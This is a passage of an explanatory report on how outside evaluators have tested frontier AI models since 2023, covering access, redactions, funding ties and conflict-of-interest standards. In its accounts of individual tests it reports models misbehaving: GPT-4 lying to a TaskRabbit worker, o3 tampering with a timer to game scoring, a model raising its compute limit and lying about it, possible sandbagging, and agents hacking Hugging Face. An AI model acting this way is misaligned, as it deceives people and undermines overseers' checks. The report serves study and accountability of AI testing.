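| Mistral | F | No |
| Z.ai | F | No |

OpenAI scored highest of the companies graded C+, which the Future of Life Institute attributed partly to its "diverse engagement with external testing". The four signatories in the index received the four best grades. This is weak evidence that the pledges worked, because these companies had large safety teams and more public scrutiny, and might have tested as much without signing. The index leaves out the other twelve signatories, including Microsoft and Amazon.

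A C+ in this area reflects internal as well as outside testing. Three of the six indicators concern the company's own tests, and each reviewer could weigh the six as they liked. A company with excellent internal tests and mediocre outside ones could therefore get the same grade as one with the opposite record.

In their written findings, the reviewers noted that five companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) had published or updated their safety frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked "genuinely independent audits". They credited Anthropic with committing to third-party audits, and advised Google DeepMind to establish an independent audit and Meta to set up ways of auditing its framework. By 2026, audits were part of the discussion, mostly as something that companies had promised or still needed.

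Meta's bounty programme had improved. According to the index, it covered catastrophic risks, whereas Transformer had reported two years earlier that it left out jailbreaks and misuse.

### Who graded the companies

The graders have their own leanings. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the Future of Life Institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risks and that several of its reviewers share that concern. One of them, David Krueger, was a founding research director at UK AISI, which is itself an outside tester. The institute said the reviewers were volunteers, chosen partly because they had no conflicts of interest. The reviewers' concern about catastrophic risks might lower every company's score, but it would not easily explain why OpenAI did better than Meta.

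Mistral objected to the method, telling Axios that the index penalised companies that release their model weights. It argued that open models, which anyone can scrutinise, were a check on a handful of companies deciding in private what is safe. Mistral has a point about independence, since anyone who downloads an open model has white-box access and can publish the results without asking the developer. But this testing happens after release, when the developer can no longer take the model back, and the pledges were about testing before release.

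The 2026 edition of the index was the first scorecard to cover two of the five questions about independence, those on pay and on other ties that might influence the choice of tester. The institute added questions to its company survey about whether each outside evaluator had financial or governance ties to the company, and whether it depended on the company for a material part of its business. The aim was to record all outside testing and to judge its independence separately.

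Five of the nine companies answered the survey: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. It was the first time since the index began that xAI had not answered. All four graded signatories therefore described their testers' ties when asked, which the pledges did not require.

The companies still supply the answers themselves. The institute says it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. If a company understated how much of a tester's income came from its contracts, the reviewers could not tell unless the tester or a journalist published the figure.

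## What private testers were allowed to do before release

The scorecards record whether a company described its outside testing, but mostly leave out the terms on which the testers worked. Those terms appear in accounts of individual tests, developers' system cards and reports that some testers publish. The same questions apply to each test: who chose the tester; which version of the model the tester got, for how long, and with what access; who published the results; and whether the release depended on them.

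These accounts are case reports and cover the subject unevenly. Testers under strict secrecy publish nothing, so the worst arrangements may never become public. Reporters are also more interested in testers who complain about a deadline than in those who had plenty of time. OpenAI, Anthropic and METR appear in most of the cases, so the pattern may not hold for other companies.

### GPT-4, before the pledges

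OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before it signed the pledges. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the company began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, the month it finished training the model, and worked with more than 50 of them. They tested early versions, including one with very few safeguards.

OpenAI picked the experts for their experience in fields from nuclear risk to education. It acknowledged that they tended to have ties to English-speaking Western countries and either advanced degrees or industry backgrounds. It also thought its choices had probably favoured risks that academics and AI firms were already concerned about. The pledges did not require companies to be this open about how they selected testers.

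The system card contains some unflattering findings. Weapons experts found that GPT-4 could save several hours on some research compared with ordinary search engines. Another tester connected the model to chemistry software and a supplier's catalogue, had it propose compounds starting from a harmless leukaemia drug, and ordered one of them. The supplier required a university or laboratory address, but the package still reached the tester's home.

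The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, had the narrower job of testing whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers and gather money and other resources without human help. ARC ran the model inside a simple program that let it execute code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. The tasks included a phishing attack on a particular person and hiring someone through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. In one exercise, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment to get a TaskRabbit worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots.

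ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of a task). Beth Barnes, who led the team, described the testers' workarounds in a June 2023 interview, *Crash Testing GPT-4*. They sometimes had the model produce several options and picked the best themselves. They also corrected some of its mistakes to see whether it would otherwise have succeeded, and a person acted as its web browser. This help could make the model look more capable than it was, which is the safer error when testing for dangerous abilities. But Barnes called some of the workarounds "hacks" and hoped to use fine-tuning in future.

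ARC found the earlier versions of GPT-4 ineffective at copying themselves, but it also never had the version that the public got. That version could take in more text at once and was better at solving problems, and OpenAI acknowledged that both changes were relevant to the weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI wrote in the system card that ARC would need to fine-tune and test the final version itself before anyone could reliably judge the launched model's abilities in this area, but it released GPT-4 without that judgement.

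The outside testers had no say in the decision to release the model. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) notes that taking part in the red-teaming did not mean endorsing OpenAI's release plans. When the interviewer asked at what point an evaluator would tell a lab not to release a model, Barnes said the team was still working out how that would happen.

### From DEF CON to Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Unlike in private testing, the companies did not pick the testers at the public DEF CON event in August 2023, but a 50-minute slot left little time for anything beyond typing prompts.

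In 2024, OpenAI recruited a broader group of outside red-teamers for GPT-4o than it had for GPT-4. According to OpenAI, more than 100 people from 29 countries, who together spoke 45 languages, tested successive versions of the model from early March to late June. They used an internal tool for the first three phases and the iPhone app for the last. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May, so some of this testing took place after the public had begun using it.

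Anthropic gave far less detail about METR's test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it released that June. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, quotes the model card's statement that METR "did an initial exploration of the model's autonomy-relevant capabilities". The statement doesn't specify which version METR tested, how long it had, what access it had or what it found.

The card also mentioned that UK AISI had tested a near-final version. Stein-Perlman suspected that UK AISI had only shallow access, partly because Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. That is a reasonable guess, since companies like to advertise generous access, but Anthropic's silence doesn't prove that the access was shallow.

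### Fifteen days with o3

In February 2025, METR received a checkpoint of GPT-4.5 (a copy saved during training) a week before OpenAI released the model. The checkpoint was earlier than the version the public got.

METR had a little longer with OpenAI's next big release, o3 and o4-mini, in April. The system card says METR's work on the two models spanned 15 days (OpenAI, 2025). METR again tested earlier checkpoints. OpenAI also shared some of its internal test results and helped METR interpret the results of METR's own tests.

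METR estimated that o3 had a 50% chance of completing tasks of about an hour and a half. It also caught the model cheating in roughly 1% of attempts. In one exercise, the model was supposed to make software run faster. In 5 of 24 runs, it tampered with the scoring instead, for example by making the timer record an implausibly short time.

METR did not think the results showed a significant risk of catastrophe. But it could not rule out that o3 was hiding some of its abilities, because this would not necessarily show in its outputs. Testers would probably need to examine the reasoning behind the answers, and more days with only the outputs might not have settled the question.

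METR was also unhappy with how little time it had. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quoted METR's statement that it had evaluated o3 "in a relatively short time" and with only simple software around the model. METR expected that more effort would bring higher scores, so the hour and a half is better read as a minimum estimate of what o3 could do.

*AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time* reported that METR's test of o3 was notably shorter than its test of o1, OpenAI's previous flagship. It linked this to other reports, including one in the Financial Times, that competition might be leading OpenAI to rush outside evaluations.

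OpenAI's account is not entirely clear about which versions testers received. According to the system card, outside assessors received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, but the passage on METR mentions only earlier checkpoints. METR may have received the final candidates too late to use them, or only other testers may have received them.

OpenAI's two other private testers for these models were Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour, and Pattern Labs, which tests cyber abilities. The system card includes some results from Apollo that are awkward for OpenAI. In one test, Apollo gave a model 100 computing credits and told it not to change the limit. The model raised the limit to 500 and then lied about it to an administrator. Apollo still thought that o3 and o4-mini were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by scheming.

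### Access to reasoning and internal documents

By August 2025, METR could examine a model's written reasoning, which it had been unable to do with o3. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how it used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning before the model's release. The review found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" of questions meant to establish whether anything about the model made METR's measurements misleading. The answers increased METR's confidence and were a sensible addition to a short test, but METR relied on OpenAI to answer accurately.

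METR published its own report on GPT-5, with redactions. Lucas Sato of METR later said that METR had removed details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had given OpenAI on 1 August. Sato said the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. For a review published in March, METR (2026) received an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers, and found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly. The review was closer to an audit than to red-teaming, because METR assessed the company's argument as well as the model.

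A review in May was much less favourable. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion in the section of its February risk report on AI's contribution to AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and how its questions were framed, among other problems.

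Anthropic still gave METR deeper access five months after the published rebuke. One case can't show how often companies tolerate such criticism. METR was also well known by then, and dropping it after a bad review would have looked terrible.

### The four-company pilot

In February 2026, METR began a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR looked for signs that AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it very hard to stop.

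Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and see their raw reasoning, and shared private information about how it used and monitored AI. Earlier agreements had required METR to submit certain reports to companies for approval. The companies could not veto this report, but they still controlled the release of their private information. METR sent them a draft as notice a week before publication.

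METR acknowledged that any company could withdraw without the public finding out, until it had approved the use of its private information. A company with alarming results could therefore have dropped out, and readers of the report would have had no way to know that a fifth company had taken part.

The companies could also redact or anonymise private information about themselves. METR mentioned redactions only if it thought they mattered a great deal to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected the pilot's design and METR's judgements during it. It had sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that were not particularly relevant to its main findings.

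Leaving out a weak and marginal claim is ordinary editing, but the motive is worrying because METR might have judged the claim differently if it had not needed the companies' cooperation. METR stood by its conclusions.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The pledges were about testing a model before its release. By the autumn of 2026, testers and some developers thought this was too late. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders had often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before launch. By then, an AI agent could already have caused harm inside the company. Apollo's example was a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face at a much earlier stage of development. Apollo had an interest in the outcome because it wanted to become an embedded evaluator itself, but the example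 supports its argument.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving outside evaluators the right to publish their findings and access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

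A month later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started this kind of work. Six METR employees received workspace and company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It opens with a summary of the redactions. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose this, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers could therefore see roughly how much was missing but had to take METR's word for much of the reasoning.

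OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised outside evaluators "employee level" access. On 16 November the company signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as apparently much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it fell short but welcomed the choice of testers and the subjects they would investigate.

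Mowshowitz quotes detailed terms that differ between testers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities, but only within that run and the access OpenAI has agreed to. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some of what it learns.

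Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what staff tell it, such as that a safety monitor was off for a week, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from a log. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

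### The terms side by side

The table compares the best-documented arrangements. "Not stated" means that the developer's or tester's account cited above does not give the answer.

| Test | Who chose the tester | Version | Time | Access | Who published | Did release depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, outside experts (2022–23) | OpenAI | Early versions | Began August 2022; release in March 2023 | Use of the model, some versions with few safeguards | OpenAI | No stated condition |
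| GPT-4, ARC (2023) | OpenAI | Several early versions, not the final one | Not stated | No fine-tuning | OpenAI and ARC | No; OpenAI released it before the further tests it said ARC needed |
| DEF CON (August 2023) | Open to convention-goers | Included models already on the market | 50-minute slots | Prompts only | Outside researchers, among others | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, METR (2024) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Anthropic, in its model card | Not stated |
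| o3, METR (2025) | OpenAI | Earlier checkpoints | 15 days | Outputs and some internal results | OpenAI and METR | No stated condition |
| GPT-5, METR (2025) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Outputs, reasoning and answers to a checklist | METR, with redactions | Not stated |
| Four-company pilot, METR (2026) | METR and the companies, by agreement | Best internal models | One-month assessment window | Raw reasoning and private information | METR, with redactions | No; not tied to a release |
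| Anthropic, METR (autumn 2026) | Anthropic | Not limited to one release | Three weeks from announcement to report | Employee-like | METR, with most of the key evidence redacted | No; it assessed the company's research |
| OpenAI, Apollo (from November 2026) | OpenAI | Released and unreleased models, checkpoints | Four months | Selected internal records and staff | Apollo, with possible redactions | No stated condition |

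Testing times from 2023 and 2025 are hard to compare directly. The figure of about seven months for GPT-4 covers OpenAI's whole effort with more than 50 experts, including the time it took to recruit them, while the 15 days for o3 and one week for GPT-4.5 cover one organisation's work. The fairest comparison is between METR's tests of o1 and o3, because the tester and the developer were the same. Testing time fell between those tests, but they cover only one pair of models. Apollo's four months at OpenAI would more than reverse that reduction, at least for Apollo.

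ARC and METR received checkpoints that were too early to show what GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and o3 could do at launch. Ee and O'Brien had worried about this gap in 2023. Apollo made the opposite complaint, that testers often saw only the final model. The two complaints are compatible, because a tester needs early versions to find problems while they are still easy to fix, and the final version to check that the fixes worked.

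None of these accounts describes an outsider with the power to stop a release. OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group reviewed the company's evaluations of o3 and decided that the model fell below OpenAI's "High" threshold for dangerous abilities. ARC did not recommend withholding GPT-4 in its published results, and neither METR nor Apollo recommended withholding o3 in theirs, so these cases can't show how OpenAI would have responded to such a recommendation.

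### Why developers and testers held things back

Developers gave several reasons for limiting access or publication, and the strongest were reasons to limit publication. Anthropic argued that some information would help malicious people and that other details, such as those about computing power and training, were commercially sensitive. It said the METR redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a plausible reason to keep a training method out of a public report, but a weaker one for withholding it from a tester who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

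Sometimes the testers want secrecy too. When ARC's evaluation team published a report on AI agents built from GPT-4 and Claude, it removed the agents' complete transcripts and more detailed accounts of their strengths and weaknesses because, according to *Managing risks of our own work*, such details could help others build dangerous agents. The worry had some basis. The developer of Auto-GPT, an early program for running AI agents, said the program was inspired by the description of ARC's tests in the GPT-4 system card.

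Limits on testing can also have a practical reason. OpenAI did not focus on GPT-4's base model, the version before fine-tuning, because the outside experts had found it hard to use. That reason made sense for a chemist with no background in machine learning, but it did not explain why ARC, which knew how to fine-tune models, couldn't do so.

The evidence on release dates is weaker. METR confirmed that its time with o3 was short, but the claim that competition was the reason came from press reports. A launch date is also the least persuasive reason to limit testing, because the developer chooses the date.

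The embedded arrangements address the secrecy problem by letting testers see far more than they can publish, but critics doubted that the testers would remain independent. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that putting auditors alongside employees was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", and that decisions about redactions would be political and commercial. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who said he had audited around 30 AI companies, worried that auditors would make friends with the staff and find it hard to criticise them. But he also thought auditors needed access to people above all, because a million documents could be as useless to them as none.

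Chiodo's two points are in tension. An auditor who never meets the engineers may not know which document to ask for, but having lunch with them every day may make the auditor reluctant to embarrass them. Shorter postings or a second team outside the building might help, but both would reduce the knowledge that made embedding attractive.

Employee-like access may even change how the model behaves. Transluce found that models behaved somewhat differently depending on who the user appeared to be, and tended to answer AI lab employees more cautiously, though the effects were small on average. An evaluator working from a company account might therefore see slightly better behaviour than an ordinary customer would, so some tests would be worth repeating from an outside account.

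### Which companies improved

OpenAI's outside testers gained the most clearly documented access. ARC could not fine-tune GPT-4 in 2023, and METR had to judge o3 largely from its outputs in April 2025. Four months later METR could examine GPT-5's reasoning, and in November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let it study records from a major training run. Publication also improved, since Apollo's agreement bars redacting a finding just because it is unfavourable. But OpenAI still decides which records to share, and its terms fall short of what Altman promised.

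Anthropic improved more on publication, partly because it started from so little. Its 2024 model card covered METR's work in a single sentence. In 2026 METR published a critical review of Anthropic's reasoning and then moved six people into Anthropic's offices. The November redactions show the limit of that progress, since access to the evidence grew much faster than the public's ability to check it.

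The best evidence of improvement at Google and Meta is the 2026 pilot, in which both gave METR raw reasoning from their most capable internal models. The report avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, so it is hard to tell whether one was more open than the other. METR also lists Amazon among the companies with which it has piloted risk assessments, but the list does not describe the terms.

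## Who the outside testers are and what ties they have

METR, Apollo and most of the other testers described so far worked by invitation. Developers let them see unreleased models, and sometimes the models' reasoning and company records. An invited tester can lose this access by annoying the developer. Other researchers test models without an invitation. They choose their own questions and publish what they like, but a developer can suspend their accounts or threaten to sue. They usually see only released products, so they have less access to lose but may miss more.

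### Who pays the invited testers

METR relies on donations. Its supporters include The Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, the Pew Charitable Trusts and UK AISI. METR has said that it takes no funding from frontier labs, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), an Axios report of 18 September.

METR does accept help in kind. It says the companies it has worked with have provided "access and tokens", which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Tokens are the units of text by which developers bill for the use of their models. It would be odd for METR to pay OpenAI to test OpenAI's model, but free tokens for other research are closer to a donation.

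METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million in 2022 from Open Philanthropy, according to the newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. Open Philanthropy was a large funder associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long funded work on catastrophic risks from AI. METR has since found donors outside the movement. The article argues that this "shifted the problem rather than solving it", because METR still depends on companies for access that no law requires them to give.

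SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, says in its principles for model assessment that it asks some companies to cover the cost of a test and accepts no money from others. It states in every public report which arrangement applied, and it refuses any funding that depends on the results. A tester that only recovers its costs has less to lose than one that makes a profit, but those costs include salaries, so a tester that loses several such contracts may have to lay off staff.

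Friendships and career ties are harder to trace than money. Page Hedley, who runs the evaluation group Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Miles Brundage, the first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, was a policy researcher at OpenAI before founding the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for outside audits (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). People also move between evaluators. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to Transluce.

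A former employee knows which records a developer keeps and which questions its staff would rather not answer, but may also have friends at the company or own shares in it.

### The argument over ties in 2026

By September 2026, the leading AI companies were looking for outside evaluators, and few people expected Washington to act quickly. Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing safety groups were too closely tied to the top companies, and that critics singled out people at METR.

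Their main example was the investigation of the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. One of the lead outside investigators was married to Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Christiano also founded ARC, where METR began. An Anthropic employee had also just left to work at METR.

A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano had joined the board only after the investigation ended. That answers the charge that an investigator's husband was overseeing OpenAI at the time, but it leaves open whether either spouse already expected the appointment, which depends on when Christiano and OpenAI began discussing it. Companies and safety officials also told Axios that AI research had always been a small, close-knit field and that people from the labs were well suited to evaluating models.

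The proposed alternatives also had problems. Consultancies such as Booz Allen evaluate AI systems for clients, which gives them a reason to keep those clients happy. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models. A rival lab would have no reason to understate problems, but it might exaggerate them, and it would get a close look at a competitor's product.

Ten days later, Huo (2026) reported in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators while questions remained about the state of the science and the field's independence.

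The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman made a broader accusation in November. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organisations that includes METR and SecureBio, had published an open letter saying that companies should use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) mapped the links between the Forum's members, AI companies and charities. He described a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among all three.

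Bak-Coleman asked how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators were called "Cleaner Futures". The post also criticized the field using METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which requires staff to consider whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less.

The map is better evidence of how independent the testers look than of whether their ties affect test results. It includes indirect ties as well as direct ones, and a donor who once bought shares in Anthropic has far less influence over a test than a company that pays the tester. Bak-Coleman named the Center for Democracy and Technology as an exception among the members, and expected the reply that some donors had moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. But the post was also about whether the public would see these evaluators as legitimate,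 which depends partly on appearances.

In a reply to the LessWrong post *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, a supporter of evaluation objected to its criticism of the revolving door and pointed out that such staff movement is common in regulation. But many regulators also limit what former industry staff may work on, and for how long.

### The rules of AEF-1

People involved in the Forum answered Bak-Coleman by pointing to its standard, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the standard dates from 4 December 2025, and Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* lists the standard's authors, who include people from Transluce, METR and SecureBio. The evaluators therefore wrote the rules for their own independence,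 although no official body had offered to write them.

AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time and comes with a checklist. Its main conditions are these:

1. The evaluator has enough access, computing power and time. At a minimum, it can put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally it can also examine the model's internals. It needs enough computing power to explore and to repeat tests.
2. The developer has no control over the evaluator. Section 2.2 reads: "The system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator."
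3. The evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", in the words of section 2.4. More specific questions follow, including one about equity stakes and another about staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time.
4. The evaluator decides on the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results.
5. The evaluator describes its methods and results openly enough for readers to interpret them.
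6. The evaluator protects sensitive information.

Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes the two numbered sections in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, and Adan and colleagues summarise the conditions on access and autonomy.

Under its principles, for example, SecureBio asks for a version of the model close to the one the public will get, and another without safety filters or safety training, to see what the model could do if someone removed them. If it thinks its access was too shallow, it says so in its public report. Developers see that report before publication and can identify confidential business information for removal, but they can't remove a result because it looks bad. If SecureBio redacts anything, it tells readers whether the missing material affects its conclusions.

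SecureBio also goes beyond AEF-1 by keeping some test questions entirely private. If a model does much better on the questions SecureBio has shared than on those it hasn't, the developer may have trained the model on the shared ones, deliberately or not. This protects the test from a developer that trains on the questions, but not from a tester who wants to please the developer.

AEF-1 therefore deals with access, pay, scope and publication, four of the five questions about independence, but does much less to address the fifth, who selects the tester. As Adan and colleagues point out, AEF-1 assumes an evaluator with enough access to be assessed, so a developer can turn away every tester it dislikes and still take part in an evaluation that meets the standard. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) complained that safety claims still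 relied entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors the companies had selected.

Some of the Forum's members have used the standard. METR included an AEF-1 checklist with its report on the four-company pilot, and Transluce applied the standard to a study of how models behave in conversations about mental health.

### The gaps in AEF-1

In the December post, Bak-Coleman complained that the AEF-1 standard's 39 references were nearly all about AI and ignored the large literature on conflicts of interest. AEF-1 is 19 pages long, while the medical journal editors' policy on conflicts of interest is about one page, yet AEF-1 missed ties that such policies normally cover.

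| Tie | Treatment in AEF-1, according to Bak-Coleman | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A past job or consulting work | No specific question | A METR team member had recently left OpenAI, one of the companies METR was assessing |
| A possible future job | No specific question | An evaluator assessing Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job |
| A rival company's stake in the evaluator | Disclosure, but no ban | Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which now assesses OpenAI |
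| Shares held by a sibling or friend | No specific question | None given, beyond an invented brother and sister |
| A donor's stake in an AI company | No disclosure required | The funding links in Bak-Coleman's November post |
| The hope of being invited back | No remedy | METR's admission that its need for good relations affected its judgements |

The strongest criticism is about jobs. The checklist question covers only people who work for the developer and the evaluator at the same time, so someone who left OpenAI last month can answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats interests from the 48 months before submission as relevant. Bak-Coleman also found that a co-author of Transluce's mental health report, which evaluated GPT-4o, had earlier consulted for OpenAI and was listed as a contributor to the GPT-4o system card.

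The job talks are less damning because METR disclosed them itself, in the disclosures section of its report on Anthropic, which is Bak-Coleman's source. METR did so even though it could truthfully answer no to the question about simultaneous employment. The general rule in section 2.4 arguably required the disclosure, because a possible job at the company under assessment is plainly a potential conflict. But that rule lets each evaluator decide what is relevant, which is risky. In the other METR case, according to Bak-Coleman, the report's checklist does not mention the team member's recent employment at OpenAI.

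Disclosing job talks may also not be enough. An evaluator who expects an offer from Anthropic, with a higher salary and shares, has a personal reason to avoid embarrassing the company, and a reader who learns of the talks can't tell how much they affected the work. Taking that person off the assessment would be simpler. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a milder rule for their guideline-writing panels, which lets a member with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

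Anthropic's stake in Goodfire raises a different worry from the one critics had in 2023, because if the investment influenced Goodfire at all, it would presumably make Goodfire harsher on OpenAI, Anthropic's rival. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire or still holds the stake.

Future access is the hardest problem because evaluators can still want to protect it even if they refuse every donation. Adan and colleagues cite work on "structural capture", in which researchers who rely on industry infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might lose them access later, even if nobody censors them. A disclosure form can't remove this pressure, since every invited tester would have to report the same tie.

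The Forum had tried to address part of this before Bak-Coleman's posts. Its September letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), calls for evaluators that no frontier AI company owns or governs and that have no other significant commercial business with such companies. The ban on ownership and governance covers rivals as well as the developer under assessment, whereas section 2.2 of AEF-1 does not cover rivals. The signatories also want protection against retaliatory lawsuits and funding that continues even when the findings are unflattering.

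More than 100 people had signed the letter when it appeared, including Ben Buchanan, the former White House adviser who had praised the companies' reports in 2024. But not all the companies have agreed to its requests. The letter also includes no guarantee that a company will have to invite a critical evaluator back, the one protection that would deal directly with future access.

The only known answer to Bak-Coleman from the Forum's side is the message that pointed to AEF-1. The December post is two days old, so a fuller reply may follow.

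### Proposals to change who pays

The rules of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body launched in July 2023, leave open who should pay for outside testing. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes philanthropic support as unpredictable and too small for the growing demand. It proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, with the Forum collecting the first contributions.

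The Frontier Model Forum belongs to the developers, so they would still be paying for tests as a group and might share an interest in keeping them cheap or narrow. The Forum is cautious about outside assessment. Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes practices for bringing in third parties "where appropriate" to confirm safety claims or supplement a developer's expertise.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a separate clearinghouse to handle accreditation and funding. This would remove more of the developers' influence, but the accreditation would have to be well designed. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. An accredited tester's approval would help a company in court even if the test was poor.

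Canada's government asks for less. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* includes flagging potential conflicts of interest in its minimum steps for any evaluator. This would help readers judge a report, but it would not change the incentives of the people who wrote it.

### Testing without an invitation

Uninvited researchers, mostly academics, journalists and hobbyists, have fewer of these ties. They use the same product as everyone else, and developers cannot remove findings from their papers. In a keynote reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury argued that outside evaluators could bring more depth, breadth and independence than companies that "write their own tests" and "grade themselves".

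Outside testers' safety research can look exactly like misuse. A graduate student who wants to know how easily a chatbot gives out instructions for a poison may send it 500 versions of the same forbidden request. The company's automated systems may treat this as misuse and close the account halfway through the study. If the terms of service forbid attempts to bypass the safeguards, the student may also worry about a lawsuit.

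*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue people for good-faith safety research that follows the company's rules for reporting flaws. The second, a technical safe harbour, is a promise not to suspend their accounts for that research. Researchers need both, because a company that promised only not to sue could still suspend their accounts.

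The technical promise is harder to keep, because anyone caught misusing a model could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting trusted outside bodies, such as universities, vet researchers, or giving people whose accounts had been closed a fair and open appeal. Either approach would take some of the decision away from the developer. They thought companies' existing researcher access programmes were no substitute, partly because these were not independent of the companies' interests.

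A safe harbour would mostly protect research on models that companies have already released. It would not give anyone pre-deployment access, and the student would still have only black-box access. It would therefore not change the promise of testing before release, but it would make it harder for a company to silence people who later found what the invited testers had missed.

A researcher who finds a flaw also needs somewhere to report it. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and another group of co-authors compared AI with software security, where people have reported vulnerabilities through established channels for decades. They recommended a standard form for reporting AI flaws and rules of conduct for researchers. They wanted developers to run disclosure programmes that covered a wide range of flaws and gave researchers a legal safe harbour. They also wanted a shared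 system for sending each report to everyone the flaw might affect, since an attack that works on one company's model often works on others.

### What bug bounties leave out

Commitment 4 let companies rely on their existing bounties for software bugs, which were poorly suited to AI models. A software bounty might pay someone who found a way to read another customer's chats, but not someone who showed that the chatbot would explain how to make a weapon.

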